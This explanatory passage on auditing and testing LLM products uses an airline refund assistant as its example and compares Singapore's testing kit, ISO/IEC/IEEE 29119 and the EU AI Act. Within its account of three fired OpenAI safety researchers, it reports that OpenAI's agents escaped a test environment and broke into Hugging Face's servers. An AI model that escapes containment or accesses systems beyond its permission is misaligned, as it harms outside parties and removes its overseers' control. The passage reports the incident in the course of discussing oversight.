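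Timing also affects what a reviewer can learn. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argues that regularly assessing a whole company is much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing one model at its public launch. A regular review can also cover models in internal use. The airline's auditor could inspect the live assistant every quarter to catch changes made outside major releases.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

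Outside reviewers depend on employees who can tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI showed how difficult those employees' position can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't give more specific reasons.

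The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a serious incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers say that Balesni, who worked with other companies on ways to monitor AI, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also say they fear that communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

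The public accounts don't establish what the three shared or whether it broke a rule. Such disputes are less likely if a company agrees in writing, before an investigation begins, on what employees may tell a reviewer and who decides unclear cases. The airline could also require someone outside the product team to approve any disciplinary action against an employee who has given evidence to its auditor.

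### What the model supplier and the product builder each have to test

The airline rents its model, so it shares the work of testing with a supplier. The supplier can test the model's general abilities and dangers and watch for faults on its servers, but it can't know the airline's refund policy. The airline can test its own prompt, documents, tools and permissions, but can't inspect how the supplier trained the model. Badagi and colleagues write that general benchmarks help a company choose a model, but only tests in the company's own field can show whether the product is ready.

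| Task | Model supplier | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Tests the model's abilities, safety and resistance to misuse | Tests refunds, documents, tools and the complete product |
| When something changes | Announces new versions and withdrawals | Reruns its own suite on the new version |
| In daily operation | Checks that its servers produce sound output | Watches payments, conversations and complaints |
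| After a failure | Investigates faults in the model or servers | Protects customers, corrects payments and adds a test |

Some duties don't clearly belong to either the supplier or the airline. If an update makes the model skip identity checks, the supplier changed the model, but the airline chose to let it make payments. This is another reason to have the refund tool itself enforce the check. The airline's contract with the supplier should cover how much notice the airline gets of changes, how quickly the supplier reports faults, and what records each side keeps.

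### Singapore's kit, an international standard and EU law

Official guidance gives companies a process to follow but few numerical thresholds for approving a release. Singapore's starter kit, the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of international software testing standards and the European Union's AI Act differ in purpose and legal force.

| | Singapore's starter kit | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
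| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary, unless a contract or rule requires it | Law |
| Scope | Products that use language models to generate text | Software of any kind | AI systems and general-purpose models, with duties that depend on risk |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own before testing | The test plan defines when testing is complete | Makers of high-risk systems must define measures and thresholds before testing |
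| After release | Calls monitoring essential but focuses on earlier tests | Testing can continue during maintenance | Makers of high-risk systems must monitor them and report serious incidents |

IMDA published version 1.0 of the kit in January 2026, drawing on a pilot with more than 30 companies and comments from more than 60. A company identifies its risks and sets thresholds, runs the tests, then compares the results with the thresholds. The kit doesn't set a universal pass mark, because an app for medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than one for general enquiries. It covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. It lists agents among the newer systems that bring further concerns, and IMDA plans to expand it in stages. For now, the airline would have to add its own tests for wrong refunds.

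ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 describes how to set an organisation's test policy, plan and monitor each round of testing, design and run cases, and report incidents. It also specifies what documents such as test plans should contain. The airline could use it to keep good records, but following the process wouldn't show that the airline's LLM judge was accurate or that it had chosen the right refund cases.

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest testing duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Before release, makers must test these systems against measures and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. After release, they must collect and analyse performance data under a written monitoring plan. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner in some cases, such as a death. Organisations that use these systems must also monitor them and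 tell the maker about serious incidents.

The duties start on different dates. Since 2 August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document them for the companies that build on them, and makers of the riskiest models have also had to test them adversarially. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company with a high-risk system should check the latest consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies.

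An airline assistant that answers fare questions and issues refunds isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The airline's main duty is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, which the original timetable required from 2 August 2026. It could test whether customers are told this with a few conversations in each language it supports, including some that begin halfway through a booking. If the airline later used the same assistant to screen job applicants, it could become the maker of a high-risk system, even though another company supplied the model.
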